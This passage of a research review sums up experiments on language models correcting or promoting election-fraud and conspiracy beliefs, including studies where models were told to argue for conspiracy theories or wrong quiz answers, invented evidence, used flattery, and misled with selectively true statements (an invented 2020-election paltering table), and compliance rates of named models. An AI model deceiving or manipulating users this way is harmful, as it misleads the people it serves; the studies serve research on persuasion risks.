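The refutation also raised confidence that the national vote count would be accurate, by 1.6 points overall and by about 2.5 among Republicans. It had no clear effect on people's confidence in the counting of their own ballot or of the votes in their county. After the election, the gain in confidence in the national count was 0.8 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

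Linegar and colleagues attribute the fading to the winner effect, the tendency of people whose side wins to trust the election more. Before the vote, Republicans finished the experiment about 2 points less confident than Democrats who had started at the same level. After Trump's victory, they were 8 points more confident than those Democrats. This 10-point swing is about six times the immediate effect of the refutation.

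Trump's victory does not fully explain why the gain seemed to fade, because it reached both the treated and placebo groups and could have raised or lowered everyone's confidence without closing the gap between them. The gap would close only if people formed a new judgement based on the result and set aside their earlier reasons. There is some evidence that they did, since a person's original confidence predicted their answer right after the treatment much better than their answer after the election (coefficients of 0.82 and 0.45). The gain may also have faded with time, or it may not have faded at all, since the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original 1.6 points.

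A loss lowers trust in the count, especially when it is a surprise. *Suspicious Minds* uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asked the same people about the accuracy of the 2020 count before and after the vote. Trust fell by about 0.52 points more among losing-side voters who had not expected to lose, mostly Republicans, than among those who had. Trust also fell, but by less (0.28 points), among people on the winning side who had not predicted Biden's victory. A surprising result therefore seems to cause some suspicion even among people who like it.

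Agreement with the rumours about voter rolls and non-citizens changed much less after the 2024 election than general trust in elections did. Because that trust depends heavily on who has just won, researchers who test a correction close to an election will learn more by asking about particular claims.

### Why beliefs about fraud change less

The effects for election fraud are the smallest among the main experiments on correction.

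| Belief | Fall in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Theories that believers chose themselves (2024, two experiments) | 16.8 and 12.3 | Unrelated chat |
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | Unrelated chat |
| Theories that people were undecided about (2026) | 12.1 | Own starting level |
| Plots behind the Trump and Kirk shootings | 7.0 and 7.5 | Unrelated chat |
| Own claim about fraud in 2020 | 3.1 to 4.4 | Unrelated chat |
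| Fraud changed the 2020 result | 2.8 to 3.6 | Unrelated chat |
| Rumours about voter rolls and non-citizens | 3.2 | Placebo material |

Party loyalty is the most obvious possible explanation, since a Republican who gives up the belief has to accept that their own side lost fairly. The effect is also similar in size to those found for plainly partisan attitudes, such as a preference between candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes an experiment in which a conversation with a model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

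But Republicans mostly respond to facts no less than others do, which suggests that loyalty does not make people ignore them. Linegar and colleagues found nearly identical immediate effects on belief in rumours among Democrats, independents and Republicans (2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 points). Republicans started with much stronger belief, however, so theirs fell by about 4% of its starting level and Democrats' by about 11%. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello and colleagues found that Republicans initially believed the conspiracy theories more strongly, but found no reliable difference between the parties in how far belief fell. A link to identity does not always protect a belief either. The ADL points out that antisemitic theories can have deep ties to religion and ideology, yet belief in them fell about as far as belief in other theories.

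Party is only one source of belief in election fraud. In a survey reported in *American Views About Election Fraud in 2024* (2024), Republicans thought that about 1.4 more types of fraud were common than otherwise similar Democrats did. People who scored one standard deviation higher on belief in other conspiracy theories thought that two more types were common. Republicans who scored low on conspiracy belief accepted fewer fraud claims than Democrats who scored high, though both groups were small. Eight days after the 2020 vote, Calvillo, Rutchick and Garcia (2021), in *Individual Differences in Belief in Fake News about Election Fraud*, found that people who believed false headlines about fraud tended to be more conservative and to approve of Trump, but also to accept conspiracy theories in general and to do worse on a test of reflective thinking. Party loyalty probably explains much of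 who believes in fraud, but less of why the conversations had so little effect.

The choice of comparison group explains even less. The first experiment by Hopkins and colleagues compared facts with a bare contradiction, which may itself lower belief, so the result may understate the effect of facts. Adding the effect of the bare contradiction in the second experiment (2.3 points) to the advantage of facts over it in the first (3.7) gives about 6 points, a generous estimate that is still only half the usual effect. The second experiment also compared facts directly with a chat about pets, much as the 2024 study did, and the effect was 3.6 points.

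The claim that fraud changed the result is broad, which might also matter, because people can still believe it after any one argument for it is refuted. If this were the main obstacle, belief in people's own, narrower claims should have fallen much further, but it fell by less than a point more. Those claims may not have been very narrow, though. Hopkins and colleagues invited participants to write about irregularities, but also about the behaviour of the media and the parties, the election's effect on public trust, and the reforms they wanted. A summary of such an answer could easily mix a checkable allegation with opinions that facts can't refute, such as a complaint that journalists treated Trump unfairly. The prebunking experiment avoided this problem by using specific rumours, and belief in them fell by only about 3 points, but its chatbot did not tailor its case to each person.

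Recruitment probably accounts for some of the gap. The choice of panel cannot explain much of it, since the 2024 study still found an effect of 11 points on Lucid. But participants in that study chose their own topic, whereas Hopkins and colleagues brought up the 2020 election, at a time when the subject was hard to avoid. Conway cites an October 2024 poll in which 87% of Trump supporters were concerned about fraud in the coming vote, compared with 58% of all adults. Participants who chose to discuss election fraud in the 2024 study changed their beliefs more than twice as much as those in the study by Hopkins and colleagues. This is the best reason to doubt that fraud beliefs are inherently hard to change, though the estimate for one topic is less certain than the 2024 study's overall result.

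The remaining explanation is distrust of the institutions that supply the evidence. The case against fraud in 2020 rests on court rulings, recounts, election officials and news reports, and many versions of the fraud narrative accuse the people behind this evidence of taking part in the fraud or ignoring it. A model that cites a judge is then citing someone the believer already distrusts. This explanation fits the 2024 study, in which belief fell further among people who trusted public institutions. It also fits some comments in Conway's study, where one participant called AI "only as credible as the sources" available to it.

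*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the other party's sources. Distrust of AI as such seems to matter less than suspicion of bias, since Boissin and colleagues found no difference in persuasion when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

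Distrust of sources looks like the most promising explanation, but none of these experiments tested it on election fraud. Hopkins and colleagues let the model choose its sources. A direct test would give two groups of Republicans the same facts, citing election officials and newspapers to one group and people from their own side, such as the eight conservatives who reviewed all of Trump's lawsuits, to the other. If the second group moved by 10 points and the first by 4, the obstacle would be distrust of the sources rather than the belief itself.

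## Experiments in which a model argues for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared conversations in which a model argued for a conspiracy theory with conversations in which it argued against one, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The January version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported three of the experiments, with 2,724 participants, and the July version added the fourth. On average, belief rose after the model argued for a theory about as much as it fell after the model argued against one. The two kinds of conversation differed more in how many people changed their minds drastically and in what people were willing to write afterwards.

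### Why the participants were undecided

The believers who take part in most correction experiments have little room to become more convinced, so Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people. They asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory that they could imagine being true or false, and to give reasons for both belief and doubt. They used a language model to check the answers and to prompt anyone who sounded convinced either way to try again. The main analysis included only people who passed this check and had a starting rating between 25 and 75.

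The survey then randomly assigned half the participants to a promotion dialogue and half to a correction dialogue. If participants had chosen for themselves, those already leaning towards a theory might have picked the model that agreed with them, and that leaning would have explained part of the rise in belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could leave after two messages, and the chat closed after ten.

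The design excludes people with strong beliefs either way. Most of the Republicans in the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues would have been screened out because they were too sure that fraud had decided the 2020 election. People who found the idea absurd would also have been screened out, and their absence matters more for judging the danger, because it is probably easier to persuade someone who already wonders whether officials rigged an election than someone who trusts the count.

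The experiments also can't show how long a promoted belief lasts. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone in the promotion group before the session ended, so they couldn't test whether the promoted beliefs would have lasted two months, the period over which they had tracked beliefs after the 2024 corrections.

### Rises about as large as the falls

Study 1 used a variant of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points in the promotion group and fell by 12.1 in the correction group. In Study 2, which used standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points in the promotion group and fell by 12.9 in the correction group.

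Promotion had a slightly larger effect in one experiment and correction in the other. Both gaps are small enough that the lack of a control group could explain them, so the two effects were probably about equal. Neither completely changed the average participant's mind. In Study 1, promotion raised average belief by 13.6 points, from about 55 to about 69, which is a clear leaning towards the theory with plenty of doubt left.

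OpenAI's guardrails on standard GPT-4o had almost no effect here. The model argued for conspiracy theories when told to, and was nearly as persuasive as the variant without safeguards. This is not true of every model, and an instruction to use only accurate claims considerably weakens a model's case for conspiracy theories, as the next section describes.

Both the promoting and the correcting model were allowed to invent evidence, and the promoting model did so more. Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checker score each factual claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). In Study 1 the average was about 70 for promotion and 79 for correction, and in Study 2 it was 77 and 89. About a fifth of the promoting model's claims in Study 1 scored below 40, as did a tenth of the correcting model's. In the 2024 study, a human fact-checker found no false claims in a small sample.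 The methods of checking differ, but a model that is allowed to invent evidence when correcting conspiracy theories does seem to invent some.

Most of the claims made by the model arguing for conspiracy theories were nevertheless accurate. A case for a conspiracy theory can include many facts about real people, dates and institutions.

The conversations also affected how people thought about conspiracies in general. Scores on a 15-item questionnaire about secret plots and cover-ups rose a little after promotion and fell a little after correction. In all three of the January experiments, correction was less effective relative to promotion among people who started with high scores than among those who started with low ones. Participants' politics made a difference only in Study 1, and their prior trust in AI made no consistent difference.

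### Very large changes of mind

Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the correction dialogues and 7% of the promotion dialogues. The average shifts were still close, so the promotion group must have had more small and moderate shifts, or fewer people who moved away from the model's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, though they want more research before anyone relies on this.

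Another possible explanation is that the scale limits how far people can move. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the reverse is true for someone who starts at 35. Because the average starting point was about 55, more people probably had room for a very large fall than for a very large rise. Comparing only people who started between 40 and 60, who could all move 40 points in either direction, would show how much of the difference remains. Unless the scale explains all of it, correction is better at producing changes large enough to take a person from uncertainty to near-rejection.

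### Reversing the effect

After the promotion dialogue, participants read a notice saying that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and answered questions to confirm that they had understood it. They then began a second chat with a model that had a transcript of the first conversation and the instructions the first model had followed. This model's task was to identify the false claims and rebut each one in detail. When participants rated their theory for the third time, they typically believed it less than they had at the start of the study.

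The average participant left less inclined to believe the theory than before, which makes the experiments easier to defend ethically. The result also shows that people can still be corrected after a model has argued for the theory, at least within the hour.

This result is weaker evidence about what would happen outside a laboratory. The correction came within minutes, from a model that had access to exactly what the person had heard. Someone who has a similar conversation at home usually won't be told that the chatbot misled them, and a friend or fact-checker who tries to help has to guess which arguments persuaded them. Being told by researchers that the AI had misled them may also have lowered people's belief by itself, because it hinted at which answer the researchers wanted next. Everyone in the promotion group got both this notice and the second chat, so the experiments can't separate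 their effects.

### How participants rated the promoting model

People liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it corrected it. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it told them more that was new to them, and found it more collaborative and less adversarial. They did not consider it noticeably more biased.

The difference in novelty is unsurprising, since most people already know at least the outline of the accepted account of a famous event, while the details that believers cite are obscure and often interesting. The promoting model may also have seemed more collaborative because it treated the suspicion the participant had just described as credible, while the correcting model was meant to dispel it.

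The January abstract reports that promotion also increased trust in AI more than correction did. Costello and colleagues measured trust with a single statement, "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT", which participants rated before and after the conversation. The July abstract still reports higher trust after promotion, but a pooled result in the text seems to show the opposite. The finding on argument ratings is therefore firmer. Participants also answered the trust question before they learned that the model might have misled them, so even the January result doesn't show that their trust lasted once they knew.

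*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. If people judge a chatbot by how pleasant and informative it seems, a developer who relies on user ratings to detect this kind of harm may miss it.

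### What people wrote afterwards

In Study 4, participants also wrote a mock social media post. Correction had a large positive effect on the posts, while promotion had little effect.

The most likely reason is that writing a post takes more conviction than moving a slider. Someone whose belief rises from 55 to 68 now leans towards the theory but still has doubts, and may feel foolish telling other people about a plot. Someone whose belief falls from 55 to 42 risks much less by writing that the evidence looks weak, because most readers will agree. Correction also produced more of the very large shifts, and people who change their minds drastically probably have more to say about it.

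This may matter as much as the ratings do for the spread of conspiracy theories, because a belief that people keep to themselves can affect how they vote but does not persuade anyone else. The posting task is also the closest this line of research has come to measuring behaviour, after the 2024 attempt to use petitions failed.

The experimental setting still differs from real posting, because no audience was going to reply. If most of a person's friends think an election was stolen, posting a sceptical view takes more courage than agreeing, and promoting the theory might then have a larger effect than debunking it. A few enthusiasts can also spread a story widely, so a small average effect on posting could hide a large effect on those few people.

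### The participants who chose election fraud

In the January version of the paper, Costello and colleagues used software to group the theories participants chose by meaning, which put 56 people in an election fraud group. Promotion raised belief in this group by 13.6 points, and correction lowered it by 5.6, though the confidence interval for the fall includes zero. The paper also reports a p-value that is inconsistent with this interval. The interval is more believable because it is what one would expect from so few people.

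Taken at face value, these figures suggest that claims of election fraud are easier to promote than to correct. The small fall resembles the 3 or 4 points that Hopkins and colleagues found. Distrust of officials and newspapers could plausibly explain the difference between promotion and correction. It may make corrections on this topic less effective, but it should not hinder promotion, because people don't have to trust officials to accept a case against them.

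The estimate for correction is very imprecise. Its interval is centred on 5.6 points and reaches zero, so it also reaches about 11, close to the average for all topics. The people in this group were undecided, unlike the committed Republicans in the earlier experiments, and the topic label "election fraud" may also cover elections other than 2020. The rise of 13.6 points is better supported, if only because it matches the results for other theories. An inexpensive experiment could test whether the imbalance is real by using both kinds of conversation with a few hundred people who are unsure about the 2020 result.

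### Truth and falsehood in other experiments

Three teams that do not include Costello, Pennycook or Rand have also compared honest with deceptive persuasion by language models. They used headlines and quiz questions, which are less like conspiracy theories, but the researchers know which answers are right.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, which is much older than current models, write honest and deceptive explanations of why headlines were true or false. The 589 participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false headlines.

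This comparison, which the researchers had not registered in advance, probably overstates how persuasive deceptive explanations are relative to honest ones. It measures how far ratings moved, and people who start out roughly right have further to move when the AI misleads them. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

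A different comparison by Danry and colleagues avoids the problem. Some participants saw only a false verdict on a headline, and others saw a false verdict with reasons. The bare verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72. Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusion were less convincing. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably harder to deceive.

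In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Participants talked live with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was told to steer the participant towards either the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right.

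| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |

Claude lowered people's accuracy slightly more when it deceived them than it raised it when it told them the truth. But people working alone would have got about 70% of answers right, so a deceptive Claude had many more answers to change. It changed about a fifth of those to wrong answers, while an honest Claude corrected roughly two fifths of the 30% that people would have got wrong. On this rough calculation, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it told the truth. Part of that difference may arise because people who pick a wrong answer are often guessing, and guesses are easy to change.

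Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined confidence more directly. Psychology students answered 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first two experiments, the last of the five was a question on which the student had very little confidence, about 22 out of 100. On that question, the assistant was no more persuasive when its answer was true. In the first experiment, it persuaded students 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

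On the opening question, by contrast, students had been very sure of their answers, and the assistant had no record yet for them to judge. In the pooled data from both experiments, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but it makes sense that people with firm views would know more and so be better able to catch an error.

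The quiz also suggests a limit to the result on conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure, and truth had no advantage among unsure people in the quiz. If the same pattern applies to political beliefs, it would be harder for a model to talk firm sceptics into a false theory than to talk firm believers out of one, and the two effects would be equal only for people who are unsure. This remains a guess until someone tests whether a model can persuade sceptics of a conspiracy theory, and a student's certainty about a physics puzzle is a poor proxy for party loyalty.

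Firm views also fell far short of protecting people completely. In their third experiment, with 420 students, the final question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question. On the four earlier questions, it had been right every time for some students and wrong every time for others, and only some of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table gives the share of students who gave up their right answer after a conversation.

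| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust an assistant that kept misleading them. Among those who received none, the assistant's record made no reliable difference (38% against 48%, a gap that could be chance). A hint that gave the wrong answer without reasons was much less effective than a conversation, at 17% against 42% overall. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

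In the first experiment, students who saw that the assistant was often wrong thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to be following instructions to argue for wrong answers. A person who notices that a chatbot is unreliable about an election may likewise not know that its deployer has a motive.

Liu and colleagues found that, with practice, people became harder to deceive. The share who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who accepted its right answers did not fall significantly. People also became more sceptical after they had caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer. Once they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer during such an argument, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

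The two quizzes probably had different results because one group knew more about the questions. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues could answer 70% of the questions unaided, so they had many chances to notice that Claude was wrong. The students' unaided score was 49%, no better than guessing. A claim about how a distant county handled its ballots is more like the students' questions, since few voters know enough to spot a false detail. Courts and recounts provided some feedback on the 2020 election, but it can teach people to distrust a misleading chatbot only if they trust the courts and recounts more than the chatbot.

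## What decides the direction and size of the effect

When Costello and colleagues allowed a model to lie, people's belief in conspiracy theories rose or fell as the system prompt specified, by about the same amount in each direction. But in their third and fourth experiments, instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by more than half, and one company's model mostly argued against conspiracy theories even when prompted to promote them.

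### An instruction to use only accurate claims

Study 3, with 818 participants, used the same standard GPT-4o as Study 2 but added a *truth constraint* to the prompts. The model no longer had permission to invent evidence and was instructed to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. After promotion dialogues, belief rose by 4.55 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6), compared with 11.9 in Study 2. After correction dialogues, it fell by 10.98 points, compared with 12.9 in Study 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

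The constraint made the model more accurate, especially when it was promoting a theory. The table shows the automated fact-checker's scores only for concrete claims that supported the model's assigned side. A claim that scored below 40 out of 100 counts as false.

| | Promotion: average score | Promotion: false claims | Correction: average score | Correction: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (safeguards removed) | 65.0 | 26.5% | 77.2 | 11.8% |
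| Study 2 (standard model) | 67.5 | 22.8% | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Study 3 (truth constraint) | 85.6 | 5.9% | 89.9 | 4.0% |

Promotion became weaker for two reasons. In 14.8% of the promotion dialogues, the model did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In these dialogues, it often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85.2%, it argued for the theory, but the effect was only 64% as large as in Study 2.

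If every promotion dialogue had kept 64% of the Study 2 effect, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points. By this rough estimate, weaker arguments account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.6 points, and the conversations in which the model changed sides account for the rest, from 7.6 to 4.55. The model's failure to argue its side thus explains a little less than half of the reduction, although Costello and colleagues say it explains most of it.

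The two causes are hard to separate, though. The software used the model's first substantial reply to judge whether it was arguing its side, so a conversation that began by promoting the theory and drifted into doubt would count as promotion. The model may also have abandoned the theories with the least evidence behind them. If so, the 64% comes from theories with better evidence than most, and accurate promotion of a typical theory would be even weaker.

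Study 3 was not separately preregistered, and its participants were on average 11 years younger than those in Study 2, which weakens the comparison between the two experiments. Within Study 3, however, participants were randomly assigned to correction or promotion, and correction moved belief by 6.4 points more. This difference is stronger evidence that the constraint favours correction than the comparison with Study 2.

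### Misleading with true statements

Promotion still worked to some extent under the constraint, because it is possible to mislead people without saying anything false. Psychologists call this *paltering*. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can do it by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or placing true claims side by side so that they imply something untrue.

In this invented example about the 2020 election, every statement in the left column is true, and a chatbot could include them all in one short reply.

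| True statement | Missing context |
|---|---|
| Judges dismissed 20 of the lawsuits brought by Trump and his supporters without a hearing on the merits. | Courts heard 30 others on the merits, and Trump's side lost 29 of them. |
| Trump's side won a case in Pennsylvania. | The case involved far too few votes to change the result. |
| Reporters found hundreds of possible cases of fraud in the contested states. | They found fewer than 475, and Biden's combined margin in those states was 311,257 votes. |
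| In 2026 the FBI seized ballots in Fulton County, Georgia, and assigned 260 analysts to check records. | An investigation is not a finding, and Georgia had already recounted all five million of its ballots by hand, with the same winner. |

Someone who reads only the left column will probably conclude that judges refused to look at the evidence and that investigators have now found some. A fact-checker who scored the statements one at a time would pass them all. Costello and colleagues call this a gap between local truth, the truth of single claims, and global truth, the truth of the conclusion they support.

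Even without the constraint, promotion did not depend much on falsehoods. In the most accurate quarter of promotion dialogues, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the averages for all promotion dialogues. But in the most accurate quarter in Study 3, it rose by only 5.1 points. Each group had only about 100 people, but the pattern suggests that the constraint did more than remove false statements. Perhaps a model told to be truthful also supplies more of the right-hand column, or hedges its conclusion. Scoring claims one at a time can't settle this, but a study could test it directly by having readers judge whether the overall impression a conversation leaves is accurate.

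### Differences between models

The 1,272 participants in Study 4 each talked with one of four leading models of early 2026. Costello and colleagues kept each developer's default safety settings and allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint came from the models' own training and filters. In the table, the compliance rate is the share of promotion dialogues in which the model argued for the theory.

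| Model | Compliance rate | False claims in promotion dialogues | Change in belief after promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. The people it talked to ended up believing the theory 14 points less. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had complied 97% of the time in Study 2, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour from one model to the next. Greater ability does not seem to produce the change automatically, since the three other models were about as advanced and complied almost every time.

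Claude, Grok and Gemini changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did in both directions, although Costello and colleagues describe the effects as broadly similar. Promotion by these three models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, against 11.9 for GPT-4o, and their corrections lowered it by 17 to 25 points, against 12.9. The newer models may be better persuaders, or they may just have had more time. They wrote about twice as much per conversation, and the median chat lasted 9.6 minutes instead of 5.7.

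The three developers whose models complied, and OpenAI, have since released newer models, which may comply more or less often. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, an improvement on earlier versions, while Gemini 3 Pro had got worse and complied with almost any request. If Claude models refuse to promote extremism but Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories 97% of the time, Anthropic's safeguards presumably treated conspiracy theories as a lesser harm or did not cover them.

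Models hardly ever refuse to argue a side on everyday political questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They report that a model declined to argue its side in only one conversation across both experiments. In the first, the chatbots moved an average of 20.3% of people, compared with 13.5% for a campaign advert on immigration. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved about 19% of people to the position it argued for, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 about 15%, and Grok 4 about 12%. The companies' models therefore differ in skill, but only moderately. On conspiracy theories, whether a model complies matters much more, since it can reverse the direction of the effect.

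### Persuasion by quantity of facts

The same model is about as good at arguing for a false theory as against it. Costello and colleagues think this is because language models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts, or claims that look like facts, and people can't check them in the middle of a conversation. The experiment that removed facts from correction dialogues supports the first part of this explanation. Most of the other evidence comes from ordinary politics.

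*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The opinions covered 707 issues. Control groups had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was just "Be as persuasive as you can", while others instructed the model to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or concentrate on facts and evidence.

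The facts prompt changed opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The appeal to moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release.

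Personalization and computing power mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the person, such as age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points to its effect. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6. The final stage of training mattered more: two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and had a second program pick the most persuasive of several draft replies at each turn. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5.2 resist promoting conspiracy theories doesn't restrain people who use a downloadable model like this one.

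Every chatbot in the British study could respond to what the person wrote, so the result on personal information shows only that *extra* information about them adds little. That is consistent with the idea that corrections work because they answer each person's own reasons. Conversations in that study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages, but in the mechanism experiment a single message had most of the effect of a full correction dialogue. This is probably because that message answered the person's own reasons, while the British study's messages did not.

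In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with about 6,500 people in total. They ran them during the campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A model argued for one candidate or side over a few rounds of conversation. This shifted preferences by about 3 points out of 100 in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland.

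In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some models not to use facts or evidence. This reduced the shift in preferences by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference. The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, conversations in favour of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and by 2.5 without. For his opponent Mark Carney, and for both Polish candidates, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions with and without facts. Vote choice is a cruder measure than a 100-point scale, so a difference may have gone undetected.

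Chen and colleagues have the best evidence against this account. They used the same facts prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. The prompt raised the share of people persuaded from 17% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10% to 14% for Grok 4, but lowered it from 20% to 11% for GPT-5. Across individual conversations, citing sources and numbers was unrelated to persuasion. The tactic most closely associated with persuasion was urging the person to do something, such as signing a petition, which GPT-5 did often under the plain prompt. But persuasion may have led to the urging, since a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

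Chen and colleagues also object to experiments that forbid a model to use facts, because such an odd restriction might make the model worse at conversation generally. Any loss of persuasion would then be weak evidence about the role of facts. This criticism is fair, and it applies to both the correction experiment and the work by Lin and colleagues.

The findings fit together better if facts are necessary up to a point and then add less. Most models already use plenty of facts without being asked, so a prompt that demands more may add little or displace something useful. In the mechanism experiment by Costello and colleagues, models told to be brief made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim added 0.3 points, the figure from British politics, corrections would have been about 2.6 points weaker. They were slightly stronger, and the margin of error makes a loss of more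 than 1.5 points unlikely. The two teams counted claims differently, so this is not an exact test, but the 0.3 figure does not seem to apply to conspiracy theories.

### More claims, less accuracy

In the British study, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. The newer version of GPT-4o got 78% of its claims right under other prompts, but 62% under the facts prompt. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. By comparison, the average conversation contained fewer than six claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

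Falsehoods do not seem to make models more persuasive, though. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts prompt. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, and Lin and colleagues found that accuracy did not predict persuasion either. In Study 4, Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini with fewer than half as many falsehoods. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to make more claims also makes more inaccurate ones.

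Even so, the truth constraint weakened promotion, perhaps because of the subject. Both sides of an argument about the minimum wage can draw on plenty of true facts, but few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, and an invented document or witness can supply the missing proof. The number of concrete claims per conversation barely changed under the constraint (12.6 in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3, averaged over both kinds of dialogue), so the promoting model probably made about as many claims as before, but ones that gave weaker evidence of a plot.

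Instructing a model to be truthful does not guarantee accuracy. According to Nature Asia (2025), the models in the campaign experiments made inaccurate claims despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those that argued for left-leaning ones in all three countries.

There is less direct evidence for the second half of the explanation, that listeners can't check claims as they go. People can notice some kinds of bad argument from the text alone, such as the illogical explanations in the experiment by Danry and colleagues, but they can't tell from the text whether a claim about a county's ballots is true. In the experiment by Liao and Sundar that McVerry describes, a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small icon warning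 that the information might be wrong, and others had a button for checking it. Nearly half of those who had the button clicked it, and trust fell only among them. People who choose to check may be warier to begin with, but the icon's failure to reduce trust suggests that a general warning is a poor substitute for looking something up.

### Who changes their mind more

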